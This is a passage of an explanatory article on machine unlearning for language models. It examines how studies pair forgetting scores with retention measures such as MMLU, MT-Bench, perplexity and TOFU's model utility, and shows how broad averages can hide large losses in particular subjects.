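# How machine unlearning studies measure retained ability, and what those measures miss

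## Why a forgetting score needs a retention score

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen information from a trained model while leaving its other knowledge and skills intact. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous collections of text. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, repeating this for every removal request is too expensive, so most unlearning methods adjust the finished model, usually with a short extra round of training.

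People want unlearning for three main reasons. The first is privacy, since models can repeat personal details from their training text. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. The second is copyright, since models can also reproduce passages from books and news articles. The third is hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), argues that a model without the knowledge needed for a biological or cyber attack is safer than one trained to refuse questions about such attacks, because a user who gets around a model's refusals still can't extract knowledge it doesn't have.

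The field's vocabulary comes from the privacy case. The *forget set* contains the examples or texts whose influence or content the model should lose. The *retain set* contains examples the model should still handle well; in the privacy case, it is the rest of the training data. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and the forget set, often with some of the retain set, and produces the *unlearned model*. Success means matching the behaviour of the *retrained reference*, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that researchers usually cannot produce this reference for a full-scale language model, so it mostly exists in small staged experiments. Hazardous knowledge fits this scheme more loosely, because no list of documents contains everything a model knows about a dangerous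 subject. Li and colleagues therefore used a sample of biology papers as a stand-in for the forget set and general encyclopedia text as the retain set.

Unlearning studies often use four benchmarks. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and unlearning should lower a model's score on them. In TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. MUSE (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores the unlearning of BBC news articles and Harry Potter books on six criteria, including performance on material the model should keep. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, 2024) uses 200 real famous people as targets and supplies no forget or retain texts for training.

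### A model that knows nothing passes the forgetting test

WMDP shows the problem most clearly. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. If a clumsy method damaged the model so badly that it picked letters at random, its score would drop to about 25%, because each question has four choices. Lost knowledge alone wouldn't take the score well below that, since a model would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them. Judged by WMDP alone, the unlearning would look perfect. But the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same four-choice format, would also fall, from 58.1% to about 25%.

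A model like this is a *degenerate solution* because it reaches a good forgetting score by losing ability in general. Telling it apart from a successful result requires a *retention score*, which is any number reported as evidence that abilities outside the forget set survived. For comparison, when Li and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr, biology accuracy fell to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only slightly, to 57.1%.

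Random guessing is the easiest of several cases to describe. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that replies "I don't know" to everything, and reports a milder form of this in practice, in which models trained to give that reply to forget-set questions also gave it to commonsense questions. A method can also destroy a model's general ability while causing very little forgetting. In the WMDP experiments, an older method called LLMU left Zephyr's biology accuracy at 59.5% but lowered its score on MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, from 7.33 to 1.00.

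Even a careful forgetting score, such as TOFU's, needs a retention score beside it. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues compute how much probability the model assigns to wrong answers relative to a correct one. They then run a statistical test of whether these ratios look the same in the unlearned model and in the retrained reference. A model that produces only gibberish will tend to fail, since the reference does not produce gibberish. But the test only covers questions about the forgotten authors, so a model could match the reference there and be ruined everywhere else. In their experiments with the larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality were unusable.

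### The two-part loss

The same problem shapes how unlearning methods train. Training works by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. Unlearning methods of this kind mostly use a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The forget term shrinks as the model loses the target material, and the retain term shrinks as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to its original behaviour there. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.

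**Gradient ascent** uses only the forget term, so $\alpha$ is zero. It reverses the sign of ordinary training, which makes the correct text more likely, so $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the forget set. This loss has no lower bound. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an already forgotten answer even less likely. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the updates from already forgotten examples do not shrink, and the weights move away from their starting point at a steady rate. On TOFU, they found that performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero, while forget quality improved only briefly before it fell too. They call this catastrophic collapse. Gradient ascent is still one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods, according to *Beyond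 Forgetting* (2026).

**Gradient difference** keeps that forget term and adds ordinary training on the retain set, so $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over retain examples. TOFU weights the two terms equally ($\alpha = 1$) and draws one random retain example for each forget example, so that compute scales with the size of the forget set. A common variant instead penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on retain text have moved from the original model's. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, methods with retain data did better than gradient ascent alone, but some models trained with them still produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set. This isn't very surprising, because the forget term still has no lower bound and the retain term has to counteract it for as long as training runs.

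**NPO**, negative preference optimization, changes the forget term itself. It borrows from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, and keeps only the dispreferred half, which here means the forget-set answers. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget term is then

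$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot go below zero. Each example pushes on the weights just as it would in gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor $2r^\beta / (1 + r^\beta)$. The factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, once every token of a twenty-token answer has dropped to a third of its original probability, the factor is 0.2. In a logistic regression setting Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights then drift with the logarithm of the number of steps, against linear drift for gradient ascent.

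NPO has no retain term, though researchers often add one. Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of this term from 0 to 5 on the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors. Performance on other material rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached about 2 and then declined. They had not expected forget quality to rise. They guess that the retain term preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer, so the model gives fluent wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as the retrained reference model does.

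**RMU**, representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that one layer computes and passes to the next, and leaves the output probabilities out of the loss. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ for those of a frozen copy of the original model. The two terms are average squared distances:

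$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \, \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \, \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is a random direction, fixed before training, and $c$ sets its length. Training moves the activations on forget text toward a meaningless point and keeps those on retain text close to where they were. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Both loss terms are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that the misdirection works by lowering the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. RMU is still used as a main baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*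 (2026).

### The utility collapse in MUSE

In 2024, Lee and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of how badly unlearning could damage retained ability. They tested eight methods. Six came from running gradient ascent and NPO in three ways each: alone, with training on the retain set, and with a KL term on the retain set. The seventh, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The eighth, Who's Harry Potter, uses a similar copy but shifts the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. They measured retention, which they call utility, by asking questions about the retained texts. These were other news articles for the news task and fan wiki pages about Harry Potter for the books task. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to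 100.

| Method | News: forget set | News: retain set | Books: forget set | Books: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 50.2 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
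| NPO + KL | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 66.2 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Lee and colleagues summarise this as a 24.2% to 100% loss of utility for every method, relative to the retrained reference. In their own results, however, four of the sixteen retain-set scores are only 13% to 19% below the reference, and task vectors scored 1.5% above it on news. On books, the original model was already about 10% below the reference before any unlearning, which accounts for most of the apparent loss for task vectors and Who's Harry Potter.

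The collapse is real, however. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term scored zero on both retain sets. Lee and colleagues stopped a run at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which its retain-set score was below the reference's. On books, that was true from the start, so by this rule each of these runs ended after a single epoch, in which the retain-set score fell from 66.9 to zero. This also limits the case for NPO, which drifts more slowly but still collapsed here.

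These two methods would have ranked first on forget-set scores alone. Their scores of zero are too low, because the retrained reference model, which never saw the forget set, still scored 33.1 and 28.9 on questions about it. Task vectors failed in the opposite way, keeping nearly all of the model's utility but removing none of the targeted knowledge on news. A model left unchanged would keep all of its abilities, so a retention score means little without a forgetting score.

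RMU, which was not among the eight methods, seems to do much better. It lowered MMLU by only one to two percentage points on the three models that Li and colleagues tried, so an outright collapse is avoidable. Still, Qiu and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that simple baselines such as gradient ascent often impair general ability, because much of a typical forget text is unrelated to the knowledge being removed. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating when the author of a certain book was born. Gradient ascent makes "The author of" and "was born in" less likely along with the name and the date, although the model also has to produce those phrases in unrelated text.

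### Retain data as a brake and as a test

Retain data has two roles in unlearning studies. During training, it supplies the retain term, which discourages changes that would hurt performance on those examples. After training, researchers test the model on retain data to get a retention score. How informative that score is depends partly on whether the same data is used for both.

For methods with a retain term, MUSE uses the retained articles and wiki pages in the loss, and uses questions about them both to decide when to stop training and to compute the final utility score. A high score therefore shows that the model kept what training explicitly protected, but it is weak evidence that the model kept anything else. In TOFU, only some of the test material comes from the retain set. Maini and colleagues test on the retained invented authors, and also on real authors and general world facts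 that are outside that set. They combine nine measurements with a harmonic mean, so one very low result pulls down the whole score.

Li and colleagues used different data to preserve the model's abilities during unlearning and to test them afterward. The retain term used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while the tests were MMLU and MT-Bench. RMU's 57.1% on MMLU therefore measures performance on questions that the retain term never included. The researchers used the chemistry part of WMDP only to measure hazardous knowledge and did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general capabilities.

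## General knowledge tests and fluency scores

Unlearning studies most often measure retained ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model can answer all of them without writing a sentence, so many researchers add a fluency score, which measures whether the model still produces normal text. These scores are good at detecting a broad loss of ability but much worse at detecting a large loss in one or two subjects, because the other subjects outweigh it in the average.

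### How MMLU works as a retention score

Li and colleagues ran MMLU in the same way as WMDP. Each prompt contains a line introducing multiple-choice questions on some subject, the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The test is zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no solved examples. The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next token and count the most probable letter as its answer, so the model doesn't write a reply. They used a public testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, to keep the prompts standard, since wording alone can change a model's score.

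The overall score is an average over the 57 subjects. It can either weight every question equally, so that subjects with more questions count for more, or weight every subject equally.

Under this procedure, the score on a question changes only if a wrong letter overtakes the right one, or the reverse. If the model's probability for the right letter falls from 90% to 30%, and the other three letters now get about 23% each, the model has become far less sure but its score is the same. The procedure also ignores everything except the four letters. If an unlearned model would continue with gibberish, and gives each letter a probability below one in a thousand, the most probable of the four letters still counts as its answer.

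Guessing compresses the scale as well. In a simple model of the test, a language model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, so its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3k}{4}$$

If a model guesses at random among four options when it can't answer a question, a score of 58% means it can answer 44% of the questions from real knowledge. A one-point drop in its score then means a loss of 1.3 points of real knowledge, or about 3% of what it had. This conversion is rough because real models have partial knowledge and can rule out some options. Still, the drop in points understates the share of knowledge lost, since guessing alone would earn 25 of the original 58 points.

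### Three measures of fluency

MT-Bench tests writing directly. Each item is a short conversation in which the model answers an open-ended request and then a follow-up. In the WMDP experiments, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored each answer on its own instead of choosing the better of two. Li and colleagues treat the result as a measure of conversational fluency and helpfulness. A model that writes gibberish gets the minimum score, so MT-Bench detects a failure that letter-ranking can hide. But the requests are general, so a model could forget most of virology without lowering its MT-Bench score.

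Perplexity is cheaper, because it needs neither a grader nor any writing by the model. It measures how well the model predicts an existing text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

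Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B. The original model had a perplexity of 1.5. RMU and their own method, also called FALCON, left it at 1.5, while LLMU raised it to 4.8 and another older method, SCRUB, to 16.5. On MMLU, LLMU and SCRUB were almost level, at 50.3% and 50.0%, so perplexity picked up a difference that MMLU did not. (SCRUB's four scores on a second model, Yi-6B, are nearly identical to its scores on Zephyr, which is odd enough that I would not lean on them.)

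Perplexity values as low as 1.5 suggest that the average is per byte of text, not per token. If so, small changes matter more than they seem to. A third older method, SSD, raised perplexity only from 1.5 to 1.6, but over a six-byte word that would compound to an increase of nearly 50%. SSD also lost 5.3 points on MMLU.

A stable perplexity is fairly weak evidence of retention. The model predicts each token from real text, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes, as it does when it writes. Perplexity also barely changes when the model loses a rare fact. If the probability of one name falls from 50% to 0.01% in a text of 10,000 tokens, perplexity rises by less than 0.1%. In the FALCON experiments, the retain set came from the same Wikipedia collection as the test text, so the score mostly measures what training protected.

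RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, uses a fluency score based on entropy, which measures the variety of the model's own writing. The score takes the model's replies to ordinary instructions and counts how often each sequence of two or three words occurs. If $f(g)$ is the share of all such sequences that are the sequence $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

and the score is a weighted average of the results for pairs and triples. A reply that repeats one word forever has an entropy of zero. A reply with 128 word pairs, all different, has an entropy of 7 bits for pairs.

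*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports fluency scores for Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, of 692.7 before unlearning, 677.8 after gradient ascent and 671.4 after NPO. These look like entropies in hundredths of a bit. If so, NPO's drop of 21 points is about 0.2 bits, which could mean a little more repetition, or replies that are 14% shorter with no repetition at all. The score cannot distinguish between the two. A low score can reveal a model that is stuck in a loop, which is a common form of collapse, but a high score doesn't mean that the writing makes sense, because a stream of random words would also score very high.

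### The WMDP results

The figures below come from a version of the WMDP paper in which the benchmark has 4,157 questions and the unlearning method is CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), not RMU. CUT has the same retain term as RMU, but it pushes the activations on forget text in a "novice" direction instead of a random one. To find that direction, Li and colleagues give the original model two prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism and one telling it that it is an expert, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The starting scores also differ slightly, so CUT's figures are not directly comparable with RMU's.

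Li and colleagues applied CUT and three older methods to Zephyr-7B, but applied only CUT to the larger Yi-34B. All scores are percentages except those from MT-Bench.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.5 | 7.33 | 65.5 | 42.9 |
| + LLMU | 45.2 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 38.2 |
| + SCRUB | 53.7 | 7.09 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| + SSD | 41.5 | 5.48 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
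| + CUT | 57.0 | 7.20 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| Yi-34B | 72.9 | 7.65 | 76.3 | 45.8 |
| + CUT | 69.0 | 7.11 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

CUT lowered accuracy on both hazardous subjects to near the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 points on Zephyr and 3.9 on Yi-34B. Under the know-or-guess model above, Zephyr lost about 4% of its general knowledge and Yi-34B about 8%. Li and colleagues call for better retention of general assistant abilities, citing Yi-34B's 0.54-point drop on MT-Bench.

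The LLMU row shows why MMLU should be reported with a fluency score. After LLMU, Zephyr still answered 45.2% of the MMLU questions correctly, which is 20 points above guessing and 60% of its original margin over guessing. But its MT-Bench score was 1.00, the lowest possible. A model that can no longer write can still pick correct letters because a letter answer requires only one comparison at one position, after a prompt that someone else has written. A written answer requires hundreds of acceptable tokens in a row, and each becomes part of the context for the next. If a damaged model chose an acceptable token 98% of the time, it would get through 200 tokens without an error less than 2% of the time.

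SSD lost more on MMLU than LLMU did, falling to 41.5%, but it kept an MT-Bench score of 5.48. Ranking the two by MMLU would put LLMU first, even though the LLMU model was unusable as an assistant.

Li and colleagues report two sets of scores for SCRUB: 53.7% on MMLU and 7.09 on MT-Bench in their main table, but 51.9% and 1.43 in their fuller breakdown. They don't explain the mismatch. They tried many settings of each method, so the most likely explanation is that the rows come from two different runs. If so, the two models differed by less than two points on MMLU, but one wrote about as well as the original model and the other could hardly write at all.

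The older methods were at some disadvantage because SCRUB and SSD come from work on image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to language models. This makes the table less reliable as a ranking of methods, but it doesn't affect what the table shows about the scores.

### Subjects close to the target

Some MMLU subjects are closer to the hazardous material than others. Virology and computer security are very close to it, while college biology and college computer science belong to the same broad fields. Li and colleagues therefore report these four subjects separately. The SCRUB row below is from the run with the low MT-Bench score.

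| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.3 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 63.0 |
| + LLMU | 54.2 | 40.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| + SCRUB | 53.5 | 41.0 | 49.0 | 62.0 |
| + SSD | 48.6 | 40.4 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| + CUT | 64.6 | 22.9 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Yi-34B | 88.2 | 56.6 | 67.0 | 84.0 |
| + CUT | 81.9 | 27.7 | 52.0 | 46.0 |

On Zephyr, CUT barely lowered scores in college biology and college computer science, but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing, and computer security fell by 13 points. Li and colleagues conclude that CUT is more precise than the older methods but removes too much, including introductory virology and computer security knowledge that they wanted to keep. They attribute this partly to the retain text, which consists of Wikipedia articles and doesn't specify exactly which knowledge to keep.

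The claim of precision is weaker for Yi-34B. Its college computer science score fell by 15 points and its college biology score by 6, so the damage extended well beyond the closest subjects. Its computer security score fell by 38 points, to 46.0%.

Comparing CUT with the older methods on Zephyr reveals something that the headline scores conceal. CUT has the best MMLU score of the four methods and by far the worst virology score. LLMU did moderate damage nearly everywhere, and its MMLU score fell by 13.3 points. CUT wiped out one subject and spared most of the others, and its MMLU score fell by 1.5. For someone who needs help with a virology course, the CUT model is the worst of the four on this test. (At least the LLMU model picks the right letter 40% of the time, though it couldn't explain why.)

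Li and colleagues also tested this kind of precision on harmless subjects. They used CUT to remove physics, law or economics from Zephyr, with passages from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, as the forget sets. They then tested the model on the closest MMLU subjects, which were high-school and college mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law, and econometrics for economics.

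| Subject removed | Removed subject: before → after | All of MMLU: before → after | Neighbouring subject: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | 58.6 → 56.6 | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | 58.6 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 56.1 | 45.6 → 36.8 |

The clearest failure is in law, where jurisprudence fell by 38.9 points, more than the legal subjects that CUT was supposed to remove. The overall score also fell sharply, by 7.8 points, partly because law makes up an unusually large part of MMLU (professional law alone has 1,534 questions). If every question has equal weight, the intended loss explains about 4 of those points, and the rest comes from losing knowledge that CUT was not meant to remove.

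Zephyr's econometrics score fell by less, 8.8 points, but that was over 40% of its original 20.6-point margin above guessing. Its overall MMLU score fell by only 2.5 points, and part of that drop came from losing the economics knowledge that Li and colleagues meant to remove.

Mathematics fell by only about one point, but I think this is weak evidence that CUT removed physics precisely. Zephyr's mathematics score was less than 10 points above guessing to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Li and colleagues had also stripped most equations and exercises out of the textbook passages, so the forget set contained little mathematics for CUT to disturb.

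### How the average dilutes a large loss

The effect of one subject on overall MMLU follows directly from its size. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ of the $N = 14{,}042$ questions and its accuracy changes by $\Delta_s$ points, then

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

Most subjects have between 100 and 400 questions. A subject with 100 questions has a weight of 0.7%, so a fall of 10 points there lowers the average by 0.07 points. The same fall in a subject with 310 questions lowers the average by only 0.22 points.

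Hu and colleagues published scores for all 57 MMLU subjects, so this sum can be done for a real case. Their method, FALCON, first selects the layer where the model's activations on forget text and retain text have least in common. It then pushes the activations on forget text away from their main directions, and when a forgetting update would work against retention, it removes the conflicting part. FALCON lowered Yi-6B's combined WMDP score from 51.0% to 28.3%. Overall MMLU fell from 61.9% to 60.3%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the model kept its general knowledge. The five subjects below account for most of the MMLU fall.

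| Subject | Questions | Before | After | Change | Effect on overall MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 100 | 72.0 | 23.0 | −49.0 | −0.35 |
| High-school biology | 310 | 77.7 | 67.7 | −10.0 | −0.22 |
| Virology | 166 | 47.0 | 31.3 | −15.7 | −0.19 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 67.3 | 58.1 | −9.2 | −0.18 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 72.8 | 67.5 | −5.3 | −0.10 |

Together these subjects contain 8% of the questions but account for 1.0 of the 1.6 points lost. The model went from answering most computer security questions correctly to guessing, which lowered its overall score by about a third of a point. Its virology score lost over 70% of its margin above guessing, which lowered the overall score by less than a fifth of a point. If FALCON had removed the rest of the model's virology knowledge, overall MMLU would have fallen by less than another tenth of a point.

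Scores rose in 21 of the 57 subjects, including high-school physics (by 5.3 points) and management (by 4.9). Removing hazardous biology is unlikely to have improved the model's physics, and changes of this size in subjects with few questions are mostly sampling error. But the average gives these gains the same weight as real losses, so they cancel part of the losses and hide them further.

Giving every subject equal weight reveals slightly more of the loss, with the average falling by 1.9 points instead of 1.6. Computer security accounts for nearly half of that drop, because its 100 questions now count as much as the 1,534 on professional law. But no single subject can move the average much. If one subject fell from a perfect score to pure guessing, a drop of 75 points, the average over 57 subjects would fall by only 1.3.

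The Yi-6B model kept most of its knowledge of history, law and social science, and the overall drop of 1.6 points is a fair summary of that. But a model that became slightly worse at everything could show the same drop as one that lost its knowledge of computer security and a good part of its knowledge of medicine. The subject scores are needed to distinguish these cases, and they take no extra testing to produce.

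### Why researchers keep using broad tests

Broad tests have advantages. MMLU needs only one prediction per question and no grader, so researchers can run it on every setting of every method they try. Because the test is the same everywhere, a reader can roughly compare how much two unlearning methods from different laboratories lower the score, if both used the same model and the same testing program. The questions are also independent of any particular forget set, so the researchers who propose a method don't choose what counts as retained knowledge.

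MMLU is most useful for detecting when unlearning has destroyed a model's general ability. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for removing hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, most of them without any retain data. Five of the methods lowered the model's WMDP biology score to between 24% and 26%. On that score alone, all five beat RMU with its usual retain data (31.9%) and the paper's new method, also called CALIBURN (28.4%). But their MMLU scores fell from 58.1% to between 23% and 27%, so one test that takes little compute was enough to show that these models had become useless. The five included gradient ascent (25.3% on MMLU) and RMU without its retain term (25.5%).

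MMLU is still the default in 2026. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) list it first among general tests for preserved utility, ahead of TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC. They take a large drop as a sign of interference with retained knowledge, and stable scores as a sign that the model kept its abilities. The first inference is sound, but the second goes too far, because the score on virology questions can collapse while the MMLU average hardly moves. Chen and colleagues used MMLU to measure general ability in RWKU, alongside retention tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. This is better than relying on MMLU alone, but the other tests are equally broad and can dilute a local loss in the same way.

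Studies also use MMLU to test methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) have a language model summarise the forget set as written refusal rules, then use those rules to screen incoming questions. The model's knowledge doesn't change, so in this setting they measure retention by the share of MMLU questions the system refuses. For Qwen3-14B it was 3.3%, against 28.4% for an earlier filter. This is a large improvement, but the dilution problem applies to refusals too. On the full test, 3.3% is about 460 questions, while virology, computer security and college biology have 410 between them, so the system could refuse every question in all three subjects and still get the same score.

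There is no agreed limit on how far MMLU may fall before a method counts as harmful. In the *CALIBURN* experiments, Yang and colleagues count utility as preserved if MMLU drops by no more than 15% of its original value. CALIBURN meets this limit on the biology task, where MMLU falls from 58.1% to 51.4%, more than four times the loss that CUT caused on Zephyr. The comparison is a bit harsh on CALIBURN, which had no retain data in that test. In another experiment, which removed knowledge of Harry Potter from a smaller model, Yang and colleagues added a retain term, and MMLU fell only from 60.5% to 59.5%.

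Methods with similar scores can also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In the Harry Potter experiment without retain data, the method SimNPO passed with 51.8% on MMLU, and WGA failed with 50.4%. Both lost about a quarter of the original model's margin above guessing, and neither score shows which subjects got worse.

A 15% allowance is generous, because MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects and guessing still earns about 25% in each. For Zephyr, the allowance is 8.7 points. If an average subject fell from 58.1% to guessing, the overall score would drop by about 0.6 points. A model could therefore lose everything it knew in 15 subjects and nothing in the other 42 before reaching the limit.

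## Retain sets and neighbour sets

Researchers decide what the model should keep when they build a retain set, whereas a general test like MMLU is ready-made. Nobody can train or test a large model on all the data outside the forget set, so each study picks a sample. Some samples are general text, such as encyclopedia articles. Others are *neighbour sets*, whose items resemble those in the forget set but cover things the model should still know after unlearning. The choice affects which knowledge the model keeps and how much of the damage shows up in the retention score.

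### What researchers put in a retain set

TOFU has the simplest retain set. The benchmark has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors, so if a model must forget 10 authors, the retain set is the other 3,800 pairs. MUSE similarly uses other BBC articles as the retain set for its news task and fan wiki pages for its Harry Potter task.

When a model learned the target material in ordinary pretraining, no such list exists, and researchers often use general text or trivia instead. WMDP used Wikitext, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it for hazardous knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a large database of facts, because its broad factual content is meant to keep general abilities from eroding. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024)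 takes its retain set from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Gradient-based methods have also been trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *CURaTE* (2026) lists all 817 TruthfulQA questions as the retain set in one of four experiments. TruthfulQA is no longer an independent test of retention for methods trained on it, and its scores can rise after unlearning anyway.

The usual retention score, MMLU, seems to depend little on the amount of general text in the retain set. *RA²* (2026) reports an experiment that shrank a Wikitext retain set from 500 examples to 25 while keeping the total number of examples shown during training the same. MMLU was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25, and across the sizes tested it ranged from 52.9% to 56.6% with no clear trend. Two scores for adjacent knowledge varied more, one between 41.8 and 52.0 and the other between 48.4 and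 56.3. If 25 passages protect MMLU as well as 500 do, the text more likely preserves the model's general processing of language, since it can't be working by reinforcing individual facts. This leaves open what happens to knowledge near the target.

### How TOFU turns three retention tests into one score

TOFU measures retention at three distances from the forget set. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), the tests contain 400 questions about retained invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. Maini and colleagues take three measurements on each:

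- Probability is how likely the model finds the correct answer. For retained authors, this is $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer $a$, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For the other two tests, it is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options.
- ROUGE-L recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the answer the model writes.
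- The truth ratio $R$ is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one. The score is $\max(0, 1-R)$, so higher is better.

This gives nine numbers $m_1, \dots, m_9$ between 0 and 1. *Model utility* is their harmonic mean:

$$U = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/m_i}$$

Suppose eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.2. The eight contribute $8/0.8 = 10$ to the sum and the low one contributes $1/0.2 = 5$, so $U = 9/15 = 0.60$. The ordinary average would be 0.73. If the low number fell to 0.02, $U$ would drop to 0.15, but the ordinary average would drop only to 0.71. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they did not want good results elsewhere to hide a collapse on one measure.

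The protection applies only when the nine numbers are combined. Each number is an ordinary average over questions, so a complete loss on a few questions lowers it only slightly. If all nine numbers start at 0.8 and the model then scores zero on 5% of the retained-author questions, the three numbers for that set fall to 0.76 and $U$ falls only to 0.79.

Later papers use the name "model utility" for different calculations. *KUDA* (2026) describes a version with six measurements on each of the three tests, or eighteen numbers in total. One bad result lowers this score less than it lowers the original nine-number score. If one value is 0.2 and the rest are 0.8, the harmonic mean is 0.69 with eighteen numbers and 0.60 with nine. Utility scores from two TOFU papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same measurements.

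Test sets at the three distances measure different things. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10 invented authors from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE scores fell sharply for the invented authors the model was meant to retain, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts. Testing only world facts would have missed most of the damage.

### Why the WMDP researchers trained on Wikitext

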